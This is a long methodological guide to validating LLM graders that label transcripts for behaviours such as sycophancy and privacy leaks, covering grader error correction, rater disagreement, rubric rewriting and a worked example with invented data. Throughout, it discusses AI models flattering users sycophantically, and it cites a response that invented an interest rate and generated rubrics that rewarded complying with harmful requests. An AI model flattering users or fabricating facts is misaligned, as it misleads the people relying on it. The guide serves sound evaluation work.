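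Some teams only need to show that a failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for this that allows for uncertainty in the grader's error rates. Suppose the limit is 25%, the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85, and the team has 10,000 graded transcripts and 100 human-labelled ones, 25 of them positive. If the team knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly, it could certify a model with a corrected failure rate below 23.9%. Because it has to estimate them, the corrected rate must be below 16.5%. With the 100 human labels alone, the failure rate would have to be below 17.9%, so using this grader would make certification slightly harder.

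### How errors in human labels distort the correction

Rater mistakes can make a grader's sensitivity look much worse than it is, especially for a rare behaviour. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are positive, the grader catches 90% of positives and passes 95% of negatives, and a rater mislabels 5% of each kind at random. The rater will mark 95 of the true positives and 45 of the negatives as positive. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the rater's, it will flag about 86 of the 95 and 2 of the 45. Its measured sensitivity is then 88 out of 140, or 63%, instead of the true 90%. A team could spend several rounds trying to make the grader catch more cases when the problem is errors in the labels.

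The corrected frequency is also wrong. With the measured rates, the formula gives 14%, the share of transcripts that the rater marks positive, instead of the true 10%. Choi and colleagues show how to apply a second correction for the rater's own errors:

true frequency = (share the rater marks positive − her false-positive rate)/(her sensitivity − her false-positive rate).

In this example, the result is (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), or 10%. The team needs estimates of the rater's error rates, for example from a sample that experts have labelled carefully. It can also use these estimates to correct the grader's sensitivity and specificity, but only if the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the rater's.

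### Rankings and verdicts on single transcripts

Random grader errors that are equally common for every model shrink the measured gaps between models but keep their order. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85, distinguishing a model that misbehaves in 40% of transcripts from one that misbehaves in 50% takes about twice as many transcripts as with a perfect grader. The extra transcripts often cost less than improving the prompt.

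A grader can rank models in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose model A misbehaves in 20% of transcripts and model B in 15%, and the grader catches 85% of the misbehaving transcripts from each. If it wrongly flags 5% of A's clean transcripts and 15% of B's, it will report 21% for A and 25.5% for B, reversing the order. Grading more transcripts would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. A team that ranks models should therefore measure the grader's error rates for each model separately, and a round of prompt tuning that brings those rates closer together can be worthwhile even if overall accuracy hardly changes.

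Averaging doesn't help when the team acts on individual verdicts, for example by removing a transcript from training data or reporting it as an incident. Suppose 100 of 2,000 transcripts contain the behaviour. A grader with sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 will flag 370, of which 285 are false alarms. Raising both rates to 0.88 reduces the flags to 316 and the false alarms to 228, and catches 3 more real cases. About 72% of the flags are still wrong, so a person should check each one before the team acts on it.

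The improvement does save checking time. If each check takes 10 minutes, 54 fewer flags per 2,000 transcripts save 9 hours. That would hardly justify a round of tuning if the team grades 2,000 transcripts once, but a team grading 20,000 a month would save 90 hours each month.

### When to stop

Before each round, the team should write down the smallest gain that would repay its cost, given how it uses the verdicts. It can then decide as follows:

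1. If the gap between current accuracy and the top of the estimated ceiling range is smaller than that gain, stop tuning.
2. If the errors traced to the prompt are too few to provide that gain, stop tuning and deal with the larger causes.
3. If the test set is too small to detect that gain, label more transcripts first. If the extra labels would cost more than the gain is worth, stop.
4. Otherwise, run the round, choose one candidate on the selection set and compare it once with the current prompt on the test set.
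5. Adopt the candidate if the 95% interval for its gain lies above zero. If one person supplied most of the labels, also check that the gain holds against a second rater's labels.
6. Stop when edits of several different kinds, such as a new definition, labelled examples and a different output format, have each had an interval whose upper end is below the smallest worthwhile gain.

The last step depends on the interval because a measured gain can be small either because the edit did little or because the test was too small to show its effect. Suppose only a gain of at least 3 points is worthwhile, and a new prompt has the same measured accuracy as the old one but gives different verdicts on 10% of transcripts. With 1,000 test transcripts, the interval runs from −2 to +2 points, which rules out a worthwhile gain. With 100 transcripts, it runs from about −6 to +6, so the team still doesn't know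 whether the edit produced a worthwhile gain.

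## What to do when the labels are the limit

When inconsistent labels limit a grader's accuracy, the team has to find out why its raters disagree, because a fix for one cause of disagreement does little to address the others.

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Raters contradict their own earlier labels, even on easy transcripts | Training, attention checks, several raters per transcript |
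| Unclear rubric | Each rater is consistent, but they split on the same kind of transcript | Rewrite the rule and relabel |
| Missing context | Raters had to guess a fact that the transcript didn't give | Show them the missing material |
| Real difference of judgement | Raters understand the case and the rule and still disagree | Keep the range of answers, or appoint someone to decide |

To tell careless labeling from an unclear rubric, the team can return 30 to 50 transcripts that raters disagreed on and ask each rater separately why she chose her label. A rater who immediately sees that she misread the transcript was careless. If two raters give sensible reasons based on different readings of a rule, the rubric is unclear.

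### Carelessness

Small lapses in attention reduce agreement a lot. Suppose two raters would agree on every transcript if they were paying attention, but each labels a tenth of them at random. Their yes/no labels will match only 90.5% of the time.

*PrivacyAlign* recruited raters through Prolific, an online panel, to judge messages written by AI agents. The researchers first ran three trials with five people each, then simplified the instructions, shortened the assignments, set a minimum length for written reasons and added warnings for contradictory answers. In the main study, each person read the guidelines, saw a practice item and labelled six items. A language model flagged vague or empty reasons, and the researchers reviewed anyone with many flags. If they confirmed that the work was poor, they removed all of that person's labels. They also removed clearly rushed work.

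Attention checks are transcripts with obvious answers, mixed in with the rest. A rater who clicks at random on a yes/no rubric has about a 1% chance of getting at least nine of ten checks right. A careful rater who gets each obvious case right 98% of the time has a 98% chance, so this pass mark removes nearly all random clickers and few careful raters. The answers must be obvious, because if the checks include borderline transcripts, the team will remove raters who hold a minority view, and agreement will rise because the remaining raters think alike. Screening raters by their written reasons, as in *PrivacyAlign*, carries less of this risk.

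Combining several raters' labels removes many of the remaining mistakes, and it can take fewer labels than expected. With a yes/no rubric, a third rater can change the majority only where the first two disagree, so only those transcripts need a third label. If pairs agree on 82% of transcripts, a majority-of-three label for 100 transcripts takes 218 labels instead of 300. The team should then compute agreement from the first two labels alone, because the third rater sees only disputed cases.

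Pooling stops helping when the disagreement isn't random. If raters in general split 55 to 45 on a transcript, a majority vote of three raters gives the more common answer 57% of the time, and a vote of nine only 62%. Pooling can also make a shared mistake more common. If 70% of raters misread a rule, a majority vote of three gives the wrong label 78% of the time.

### Rewriting an unclear rubric

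Suppose raters keep splitting on replies that praise a weak essay and then list its faults. Some count the praise as sycophancy, and others think the criticism cancels it. More raters won't settle this, but a rule can. The team can work through such problems as follows:

1. Collect the split transcripts, with the raters' reasons.
2. For each one, write down the question that the two raters answered differently, such as "Does praise count if accurate criticism follows it?"
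3. Group the transcripts by question and start with the question that causes the most splits.
4. Have the person responsible for the rubric answer it in a written rule, with one example on each side of the line.
5. Have raters label fresh transcripts independently under the new rule, and compare agreement.
6. Repeat until the remaining splits have no question in common.

The transcripts in the fifth step must be fresh because raters will remember the discussion and because some of the original splits were chance. If each rater gives the less common answer 10% of the time on every transcript, pairs will agree on 82% of the previously split transcripts when they relabel them, even if nobody has changed the rule.

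Testing the new rule only on the kind of transcript it affects also requires fewer transcripts. Detecting a rise in overall agreement from 82% to 88% takes about 550 transcripts under each version of the rule. If agreement on praise-then-criticism replies rises from 55% to 85%, about 35 such replies under each version are enough. The 55% must be calculated from all the praise-then-criticism replies in the first sample, not just those on which raters disagreed. Once the rule is settled, the team has to relabel the affected reference transcripts, add the rule to the grader prompt and estimate the ceiling again.

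The rubric can change the labels a great deal. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of model responses for which people had already chosen the better one. They kept difficult pairs, such as those where the worse response was much longer or better formatted. Two people then judged a random sample of 100 pairs, once with criteria written by human experts and once with criteria written by a Gemini model. A Gemini grader also judged these pairs.

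| Who judged | Human-written rubric | Model-generated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% correct | 61.0% correct |
| Gemini | 83.0% correct | 54.0% correct |

People using the generated rubrics did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. They didn't judge any pairs without a rubric, so the generated criteria may have misled them or just failed to help. Some criteria were clearly misleading. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written criteria required the response to notice this and ask for the rate, while the generated ones checked the arithmetic and so favoured a response that had made up a rate of 3%.

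On safety questions, the generated criteria misled a Gemini 3 Flash grader, which chose the better response 25% of the time with them and 91% of the time with the human criteria. The generated criteria often rewarded doing what the user asked and left out the requirement to refuse. A team that has a model draft its rubric for a harmful behaviour should therefore check the draft for missing criteria as well as bad ones.

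Zhang and colleagues had two experts independently draft each human rubric, seeing only the user's request, so the responses couldn't influence the criteria. Each criterion was a yes/no question about one requirement. A senior reviewer merged the drafts, kept what both experts supported and removed anything subjective or ambiguous.

### When a clearer rule measures the wrong thing

Removing ambiguous criteria makes a rubric easier to apply, but some of those criteria may have described the behaviour the team cares about. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their yes/no checklists put "verifiability over nuance". High agreement also doesn't show that a rule is right. Two people who followed the arithmetic checklist for the savings question would agree on the wrong response.

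Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are sycophantic in the sense the team intends, and raters often disagree about them. The team replaces its rubric with a simpler rule that counts a transcript as sycophantic if the model changes its answer after the user objects. Raters now agree on 98% of transcripts. The rule catches 60 of the 100 cases but misses 40 in which the model flattered the user without changing an answer. It also counts 20 other transcripts in which the model rightly corrected a mistake. The measured frequency is 8%, close to the true 10%, so the problem is easy to miss. The formula for correcting a grader's frequency estimate can't fix it, because the formula treats the labels as the definition of the behaviour.

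Before the team adopts a narrower rule, people who know the evaluation's purpose should label a sample by their own judgement. Comparing their labels with those the new rule produces shows which cases the rule leaves out and which it adds. If it leaves out an important group, adding a second rule for that group is usually better than returning to the vague original.

### Missing context

The workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates ambiguity from vagueness. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to show what the speaker meant, and vague if a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. A better definition can fix vagueness but not ambiguity. For example, a longer definition of deception won't help raters tell whether a user was joking.

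Missing context can make labels less reliable, as *PrivacyAlign* shows. Raters judged whether each of two messages leaked private information and whether it left out something relevant to the task, but they couldn't see the emails, files and stored memories that the agent had used to write the messages. They therefore had to judge omissions mainly by comparing the two messages, so anything missing from both was hard to notice.

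Pairs of raters agreed on 78.4% of the leak labels (kappa 0.56) and 75.8% of the omission labels (kappa 0.12). The researchers attribute the second kappa largely to the rarity of omissions, which raters marked on 16.5% of messages. Rarity does lower kappa, but the omission labels are also unreliable. The figures imply that a second rater would confirm only about 27% of the omissions a first rater marked, compared with 16.5% by chance. Letting raters see the agent's sources would probably help more than adding raters.

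Reading a long record takes time, so a team may prefer to give raters a neutral list of the relevant facts. In *PrivacyAlign*, raters committed to their labels, then saw a model-written comparison of the information in the two messages and could revise. This helps people catch oversights, but the team should measure agreement on the first labels, because the revised ones are not independent. If nobody can supply the missing fact, a "can't tell" option is better than making raters guess.

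### When more than one rating is defensible

Some disagreement remains after raters have paid attention, understood the rule and seen everything relevant. One reason to keep it is that whether something counts as flattery or a breach of privacy depends partly on how people take it. *PrivacyAlign* argues that human judgement helps define privacy violations as well as detect them. If 20% of people would object to a disclosure, a majority vote of five randomly chosen raters will record an objection only 6% of the time, so the final labels will hardly show that anyone minded.

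A single rater may also find two answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine what happens when such raters have to pick one. The following example applies their reasoning to one message that may be toxic. Raters who accept both answers pick one at random when forced to choose. Each grader has labelled the message many times, both when forced to choose one answer and when allowed to select both.

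| | People | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select only "yes" | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Select only "no" | 40% | 40% | 55% |
| Select both | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Answer "yes" when forced to choose | 45% | 60% | 45% |
| Include "yes" when free to select both | 60% | 60% | 45% |

Under forced choice, grader B matches people perfectly, while grader A gives the wrong majority answer. But when both options can be selected, A's answers match people's exactly. A looks worse under forced choice only because it answers "yes" in every doubtful case, while people answer "yes" in half of them. Suppose the team wants to filter out any message that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. This message qualifies, and A would remove it but B would not, yet forced-choice labels would have led the team to choose B.

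Guerdan and colleagues prove that the number of people who would have accepted both answers can't be determined from forced choices alone, unless the instructions specify what raters should do in every doubtful case. Collecting more forced-choice labels doesn't help, because many different mixtures of opinion produce the same 45%.

In experiments on 11 rating tasks with 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that forced-choice validation could select a grader that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. In an earlier version with eight models, the best grader on a toxicity task, Mistral Small, ranked second to last under forced choice. These results show how large the problem could be, but not how large it usually is, because the existing datasets had only forced-choice human labels and the researchers had to simulate how often people would have accepted a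 second answer. They varied this rate over the range they had measured in the models.

Guerdan and colleagues' simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. If that isn't practical, raters can select every answer they consider reasonable. The team then finds the share of people who included each answer, does the same for the grader, and adds up the squared differences. In the table, people included "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 70% of the time. Grader A's score is 0, and grader B's is 0.15² + 0.15², or 0.045. A lower score is better, so the team would choose A by this measure.

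A team that already has forced-choice labels can keep them. On a small subset, it can ask raters for both a forced choice and every answer they would accept, then use the pairs to estimate how people settle doubtful cases. In the simulations, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as full information. If a team has only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the full spread of answers instead of the majority label. This worked nearly as well as their own measure until about 20% to 30% of the people who had chosen the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one.

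### Grading against the distribution of answers

To keep real differences in the reference, a team can score the grader on how well it predicts the share of raters who would give each label. A common measure adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. It runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for a prediction that gives no weight to any label the raters used. Suppose 60% of raters answer "yes" and 40% "no":

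| Grader's prediction | Matches the majority label | Distance from raters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% "yes" | Yes | 0.80 |
| 65% "yes" | Yes | 0.10 |
| 45% "yes" | No | 0.30 |

Although the third grader gets the majority vote wrong, it is much closer to the raters' actual split than the first, which gets the majority right but doesn't show that four in ten raters disagree. Running a grader many times and counting its verdicts is often a poor way to predict this split, because a grader that gives a transcript the same verdict on every run will always predict unanimity.

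The main drawback is that this method needs many raters. With only five raters on this transcript, even a perfect prediction of 60% would be an average distance of 0.33 from the observed shares, because those shares would vary so much from sample to sample. With 100 raters, the average would be 0.08. Most teams cannot afford 100 raters for every transcript, but they can average the distance over many transcripts and compare it with the distance that sampling alone would produce.

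Lail (2026) made this comparison in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, using ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs that each have 100 human labels in the same three categories as MNLI. Lail split each pair's labels into two halves of 50, which differed by 0.158 on average. GPT-5.6 Terra's predictions were off by about three times as much, although its stated confidence averaged over 90 out of 100. Lail treats 0.158 as the limit, but that figure includes sampling error from both halves. A perfect prediction would have no sampling error and should differ from either half by only about 0.11, so the grader had even more room to improve.

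### When the team needs one answer

A developer who enforces a policy can't act on a distribution of labels, because a moderation system has to remove a message or leave it up, and users need to know the rule in advance. Raters' opinions about what a policy should forbid are also poor evidence of what it does forbid. The developer can reasonably appoint one person or a small group to decide disputed cases and treat their decisions as correct.

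Using one authority's labels as the reference makes the correct label clear, but those labels may not be consistent, so the team needs repeat labels from the authority to estimate the accuracy limit. The authority's written reasons help other raters apply the same standard. The evaluation also supports a narrower claim. An authority's labels can support "the model breaks our policy in 4% of transcripts", but "users would feel deceived in 4% of transcripts" needs labels from people like those users.

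The two approaches can work together. Guerdan and colleagues would let whoever uses the grader decide how to treat doubtful cases. If the share of raters who gave each answer is saved, a content filter can remove anything that 30% of raters call toxic, and a public incident report can require 90%. The individual labels are worth keeping even when one person has the final say, because a team that saves only that person's decision would have to pay for new labels if the policy changed.

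### Where to buy more labels

With more labels, a team can estimate more precisely what raters in general would say, but the raters will still disagree. Lail showed this with 500 three-sided dice of known bias. A grader predicted how each die would fall, and Lail then revealed up to ten rolls. The estimate of the grader's ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimate of the dice's randomness stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892.

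It may be better to buy labels for items where the team knows little about how raters would answer, which may not be the items where raters disagree. Lail's method counts the grader's prediction as a number of human labels, estimated from the labels already collected. On ChaosNLI, this number was about five. With that weight, if a grader predicts 70% "yes" and four of ten raters have said "yes", the combined estimate is (0.7 × 5 + 4)/15, or 50%.

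Suppose transcript A has ten labels, evenly split, and the grader also predicts 50% "yes". Transcript B has no labels, and the grader predicts 90% "yes". Total uncertainty, which mixes ignorance with disagreement, is higher for A. But a new label can move A's estimate by only 3 points, while a "no" on B would move its estimate from 90% to 75%. Under this model, a label on B removes about 2.6 times as much squared error on average as a label on A.

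To test this on ChaosNLI, Lail revealed between zero and ten labels per item and selected a tenth of the items for more labels. The figures below show the total reduction in prediction error from the extra labels across those items.

| How the items were chosen | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Choosing items for labelling by ignorance rather than total uncertainty removed 83% more error. The 95% interval for the difference was 1.7 to 11.9, so the true advantage could be much smaller. Lail also found no advantage when fewer items were labelled.

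Choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well, because the method gave nearly equal weight to all the grader's predictions and so relied mostly on label counts. In a simulation where the items had equal weights and equal numbers of labels, ranking by ignorance had no advantage over ranking by total uncertainty. A team can therefore start with its least-labelled transcripts, which requires no model. However, labels bought to measure agreement still need a random or reweighted sample.

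### What to report

A reader needs four facts to interpret a grader's accuracy:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Raters per item | Three independent raters for each of 200 transcripts |
| Agreement, with its interval | Pairs agreed on 82% of transcripts (95% interval 78% to 86%) |
| Kind of reference label | Majority of the three original labels, with no discussion |
| Estimated ceiling | 82% to 97%, if agreement is exactly 82% |

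If the grader in this example scored 88%, a reader could see that it might already be at the limit or have 9 points left to gain. For a rare behaviour, the report should also give kappa and the share of one rater's positives that another rater confirms.

When the number of raters varies, the report should give the range as well as the average. *PrivacyAlign* does this, with two to six raters for each training item and three to five for each test item. The report should also state how many raters and labels the team removed, and why. The *PrivacyAlign* researchers checked and then dropped labels that raters had marked "unsure", and dropping such labels tends to raise agreement.

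## A worked example: equal accuracy, opposite decisions

Suppose two teams each have a grader that decides whether a reply is sycophantic. In both projects, five raters independently label the same 400 transcripts "yes" or "no". Any two raters agree on 82% of the transcripts, and the grader matches a randomly chosen rater on 82%. But team A should stop tuning its grader prompt, while team B still has about 24 clear mistakes to investigate.

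The data in this example are invented. The counts below are the averages expected under the stated assumptions, and a real sample would vary around them. Real graders get scores similar to those in the example. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), a GPT-4o grader matched the majority label of three people on 81.5% of 300 responses, and the people agreed with each other on 75.2%.

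### How the five raters vote

In Project A, 64% of the transcripts are clear, and every rater labels them correctly. Raters in general are evenly divided on the other 36%, so each vote on those is a coin flip. This is the model in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009), which assumes that people agree on easy items and guess on hard ones. In Project B, all transcripts are equally hard, and each rater has a 10% chance of mislabelling any one of them.

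These are the two extremes from the earlier ceiling calculation. They give the same agreement between pairs but different votes among five raters.

Five coin flips have 32 equally likely outcomes. Two of these are unanimous, 10 split four to one and 20 split three to two. Project A has 144 divided transcripts, so 9 of them will get unanimous labels by chance, 45 will split four to one and 90 will split three to two. The 256 clear transcripts bring the unanimous total to 265.

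| Vote | Project A | Project B: probability | Project B: count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 256 + 9 = 265 | 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵ = 59.05% | 236 |
| Four to one | 45 | 5 × (0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1⁴) = 32.85% | 131 |
| Three to two | 90 | 10 × (0.9³ × 0.1² + 0.9² × 0.1³) = 8.10% | 32 |

If "yes" and "no" are equally common, kappa is 0.64 in both projects. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman show that, under their model, kappa estimates the share of easy items. That estimate is correct for Project A, but for Project B it would mean that 36% of the transcripts divide people, when none do.

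### Testing the two graders

Project A's grader is right on every clear transcript and can do no better than chance on the divided ones, so 82% is its accuracy limit. Project B's grader makes mistakes unrelated to rater disagreement on 10% of transcripts, so its accuracy is 8 points below its limit of 90%. Neither team knows this at the start, but each can count how often its grader disagrees with the majority of the five raters.

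| Vote | A: grader contradicts the majority | B: grader contradicts the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4.5 of 265 | 23.6 of 236 |
| Four to one | 22.5 of 45 | 13.3 of 131 |
| Three to two | 45 of 90 | 5.8 of 32 |
| All transcripts | 72 of 400 | 42.7 of 400 |
| Match with the majority | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Ceiling against the majority | 82.0% | 99.1% |

The four or five unanimous errors in Project A come from the nine divided transcripts on which all five coin flips agreed. When pairs of raters agree on 82% of 400 transcripts, a perfect grader will contradict at most 4.5 unanimous labels on average, however the disagreement is spread. The chance that it would contradict ten or more is below 2%, so noisy labels can't explain the 24 errors in Project B.

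Using the majority label doesn't help Project A's grader. In Project B it raises the grader's score by 7 points and the ceiling by 9, so the gap between them widens slightly.

### What each team should do

Team A should stop tuning, since its grader's accuracy on these labels can't measurably improve. Adding raters won't raise the ceiling. The team should read the 135 split transcripts and look for a question that the rubric doesn't answer. If a new rule settled half of these transcripts, the ceiling would rise from 82% to 91%, and the grader could reach 91% once the rule was added to its prompt.

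The team should also have some raters relabel the split transcripts. In their work on metaphor, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman found that annotators withdrew some of their labels when they returned to a text after four to eight weeks. If team A's raters also change their answers, they were probably guessing rather than reading the rule differently.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recommend testing systems only on items where all annotators agreed. Project A's grader would score 98% on its 265 unanimous transcripts. That is good evidence that the grader handles clear cases, but testing only on unanimous transcripts leaves out a third of the evaluation, including most of the transcripts that the rubric needs to settle.

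Team B should read the 24 transcripts on which its grader contradicts all five raters. It should first check whether the errors are mostly false "yes" verdicts or mostly false "no" verdicts. If half of the transcripts are sycophantic and the grader's mistakes are random, about 12 of the 24 errors will be false "yes" verdicts.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives a real example of one-sided errors. Its sycophancy grader flagged all 131 responses that a majority of three annotators had flagged. The grader's kappa of 0.84 implies that it also flagged about 24 of the 168 responses that the majority had passed. A team that saw this pattern would start by narrowing the grader's definition of sycophancy.

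Team B should then run several prompts and models on the 24 transcripts, along with a sample of transcripts that the grader got right, to catch any new errors. The results should show whether the prompt or the model is limiting the grader's accuracy.

Halving the grader's mistakes would raise its agreement with one rater from 82% to 86%, and with the majority of five raters from 89% to 94%. The team would have to confirm this on new transcripts. If the old and new graders differ on 10% of transcripts and the reference is the majority vote of three raters, the team would need about 345 transcripts to detect a real gain of 5 points. Labelling them would take about 750 ratings if the third rater votes only where the first two disagree.

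### What fewer raters would have missed

With two raters, the projects would look identical. In each, the raters would agree on 328 transcripts, and the grader would disagree with them on 36 of these. In Project A, the raters would agree by chance on 72 of the divided transcripts, and the 36 disagreements are half of those. In Project B, almost all 36 are the grader's own mistakes.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) faced this problem with real data in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Two research assistants read each of 160 conversations and recorded which arguments the chatbot had raised. They agreed with each other 72.9% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet 4 grader agreed with them 79.0% of the time. Conlon and Schwardmann show that these figures are consistent with a human accuracy of 84% and a grader accuracy of 93%, with errors spread evenly as in Project B.

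The same figures also fit a perfect grader. If people are unanimous on 41% of the judgements and about 35% of them dissent on each of the rest, two people will agree 72.9% of the time, and a grader that always gives the more common answer will match one person 79.0% of the time. Two ratings per conversation can't show which explanation is right.

With three raters, both projects would have 292 unanimous transcripts and 108 that split two to one. But the grader would match the majority on 54 of the split transcripts in Project A and 89 in Project B. A grader would almost never predict 89 of 108 coin flips correctly, so team B could already reject the idea that its raters are evenly divided on those transcripts.

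With three raters, Team A still couldn't reliably tell its project from one where 30% of raters dissent on 43% of transcripts and nobody dissents on the rest. Pairs of raters would again agree on 82% of transcripts, but the ceiling would be 87%. A grader scoring 82%, with all its mistakes on the disputed transcripts, would match the majority of three raters on about 63 of 108 split transcripts. The expected number in Project A is 54, with a margin of error of about 10. With five raters, such a grader would match the majority on 62% of split transcripts, compared with 50% in Project A, and the margin of about 8 points would be small enough to tell the two apart.

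The GPT-4o grader that matched the majority judgement of three people on 81.5% of responses could also be at its accuracy limit or as much as 13 points below it. Agreement between people was 75.2%, which allows a limit of up to 94% against that majority.

There is also a mathematical reason to use five raters. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) cites a 1964 result that separating *m* types of item by their vote counts takes at least 2*m* − 1 votes per item. A team that wants to estimate the shares of three types of transcript (clear "yes", clear "no" and disputed), and how raters vote on each, therefore needs five votes per transcript, although four are enough to tell Project A from Project B.

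Running a grader five times doesn't replace five raters. Zhang and Martinez (2025) had each of seven open models judge every item ten times (*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*). On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

### Reading a result between the two

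Most real projects will fall between A and B. If two raters disagree on a transcript with probability *u*, five raters will split three to two with probability 2.5*u*². Three-to-two splits are therefore least common when every transcript has the same *u*, as in Project B, and most common when each transcript's *u* is either 0 or one half, as in Project A. For 400 transcripts and 82% agreement, the number of these splits limits the ceiling as follows.

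| Three-to-two splits | Ceiling, one rater | Ceiling, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 90.0% | 99.1% |
| 45 | 87.7% to 89.5% | 94.2% to 98.2% |
| 60 | 85.5% to 88.6% | 89.3% to 96.4% |
| 75 | 83.6% to 87.2% | 85.3% to 93.2% |
| 90 | 82.0% | 82.0% |

Suppose a team finds 60 three-to-two splits and its grader scores 82% against one rater. Ignoring sampling error, the grader is about 4 to 7 points below the ceiling, and the rubric probably has a gap as well. If the grader contradicts 15 unanimous labels, the team should work on those first, because they are the errors the team can most confidently attribute to the grader. If the grader contradicts only two or three, most of the avoidable errors are on transcripts where most but not all raters agree, and a clearer rule may help both the raters and the grader.

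Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2010), in *Some Empirical Evidence for Annotation Noise in a Benchmarked Dataset*, found a mixture of this kind. They paid 441 online workers to judge whether one text followed from another and collected 20 answers for each of 800 pairs. A model with only clear "yes" and clear "no" pairs fitted the votes badly. Adding a third group, about 20% of the pairs, on which workers were nearly evenly divided, gave a good fit. Workers also made mistakes on 10% to 20% of the clear pairs.

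If five of these workers labelled 400 such pairs, about 105 pairs would split three to two. With the same overall agreement of 69.5%, there would be 93 such splits if the error rate were the same on every pair, and 153 if the pairs were a mixture of unanimous and evenly divided ones. The votes are therefore closer to Project B's pattern, even though a fifth of the pairs are close to coin flips. Under the fitted model, a grader scored against one worker's labels can reach at most 79% accuracy.

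A grader's errors can fall mostly on disputed responses, as Project A's do, but still lean in one direction. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), four annotators sorted 48 responses into three classes as a check on a sycophancy benchmark. The grader matched their majority on 82.9% of the 35 responses used for the comparison. Its kappa with their unanimous labels was 0.93, so most of its errors were on disputed responses. When it erred, it nearly always marked a response incorrect that the annotators had called correct, whereas coin flips would produce errors in both directions. The grader may apply a stricter standard in borderline cases, though there were only six errors to judge from.

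### Would 100 transcripts have been enough?

With 100 transcripts, Project A would have about 22 three-to-two splits and Project B about 8. A team that treated 15 or more splits as Project A's pattern would misclassify either project about 2% of the time. But a team that found exactly 15 would have a margin of error of 7, so its result would be consistent with either project or anything between them.

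The errors on unanimous transcripts would be less informative. Project A's grader would make about one and Project B's about six, and chance could easily bring those figures closer together. Six errors out of 59 are consistent with a true error rate of 5% to 20%, compared with 7% to 15% for 24 out of 236. Six examples may also be too few to show a pattern in the grader's mistakes.

Team A would struggle to tell which kinds of transcript divide its raters. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), three annotators labelled 50 items with helpful images and 50 with misleading ones. With samples of that size, the study could detect only differences in agreement of about 15 points or more.

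| Design | Ratings | Cost at $2 each | Can it tell A from B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters, 400 transcripts | 800 | $1,600 | No |
| Three raters, 400 transcripts | 1,200 | $2,400 | Only by using the grader's verdicts on split transcripts |
| Five raters, 100 transcripts | 500 | $1,000 | Usually, but with few errors to read |
| Five raters, 400 transcripts | 2,000 | $4,000 | Yes |

It makes sense to start with five raters on 100 transcripts, which costs less than two raters on 400 and reveals more about the labels. A team that finds close to 8 or 22 three-to-two splits can act on the result. A team that finds about 15, or needs more errors to read, can pay $3,000 to have the other 300 transcripts rated.

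The later labels should come from the same mix of raters. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman collected their 20 answers in two batches with the same instructions and pay, yet a three-group model that fitted one batch did not fit the other. They suspected that different people were online at different hours. A team that adds a second batch should therefore compare it with the first before combining them.
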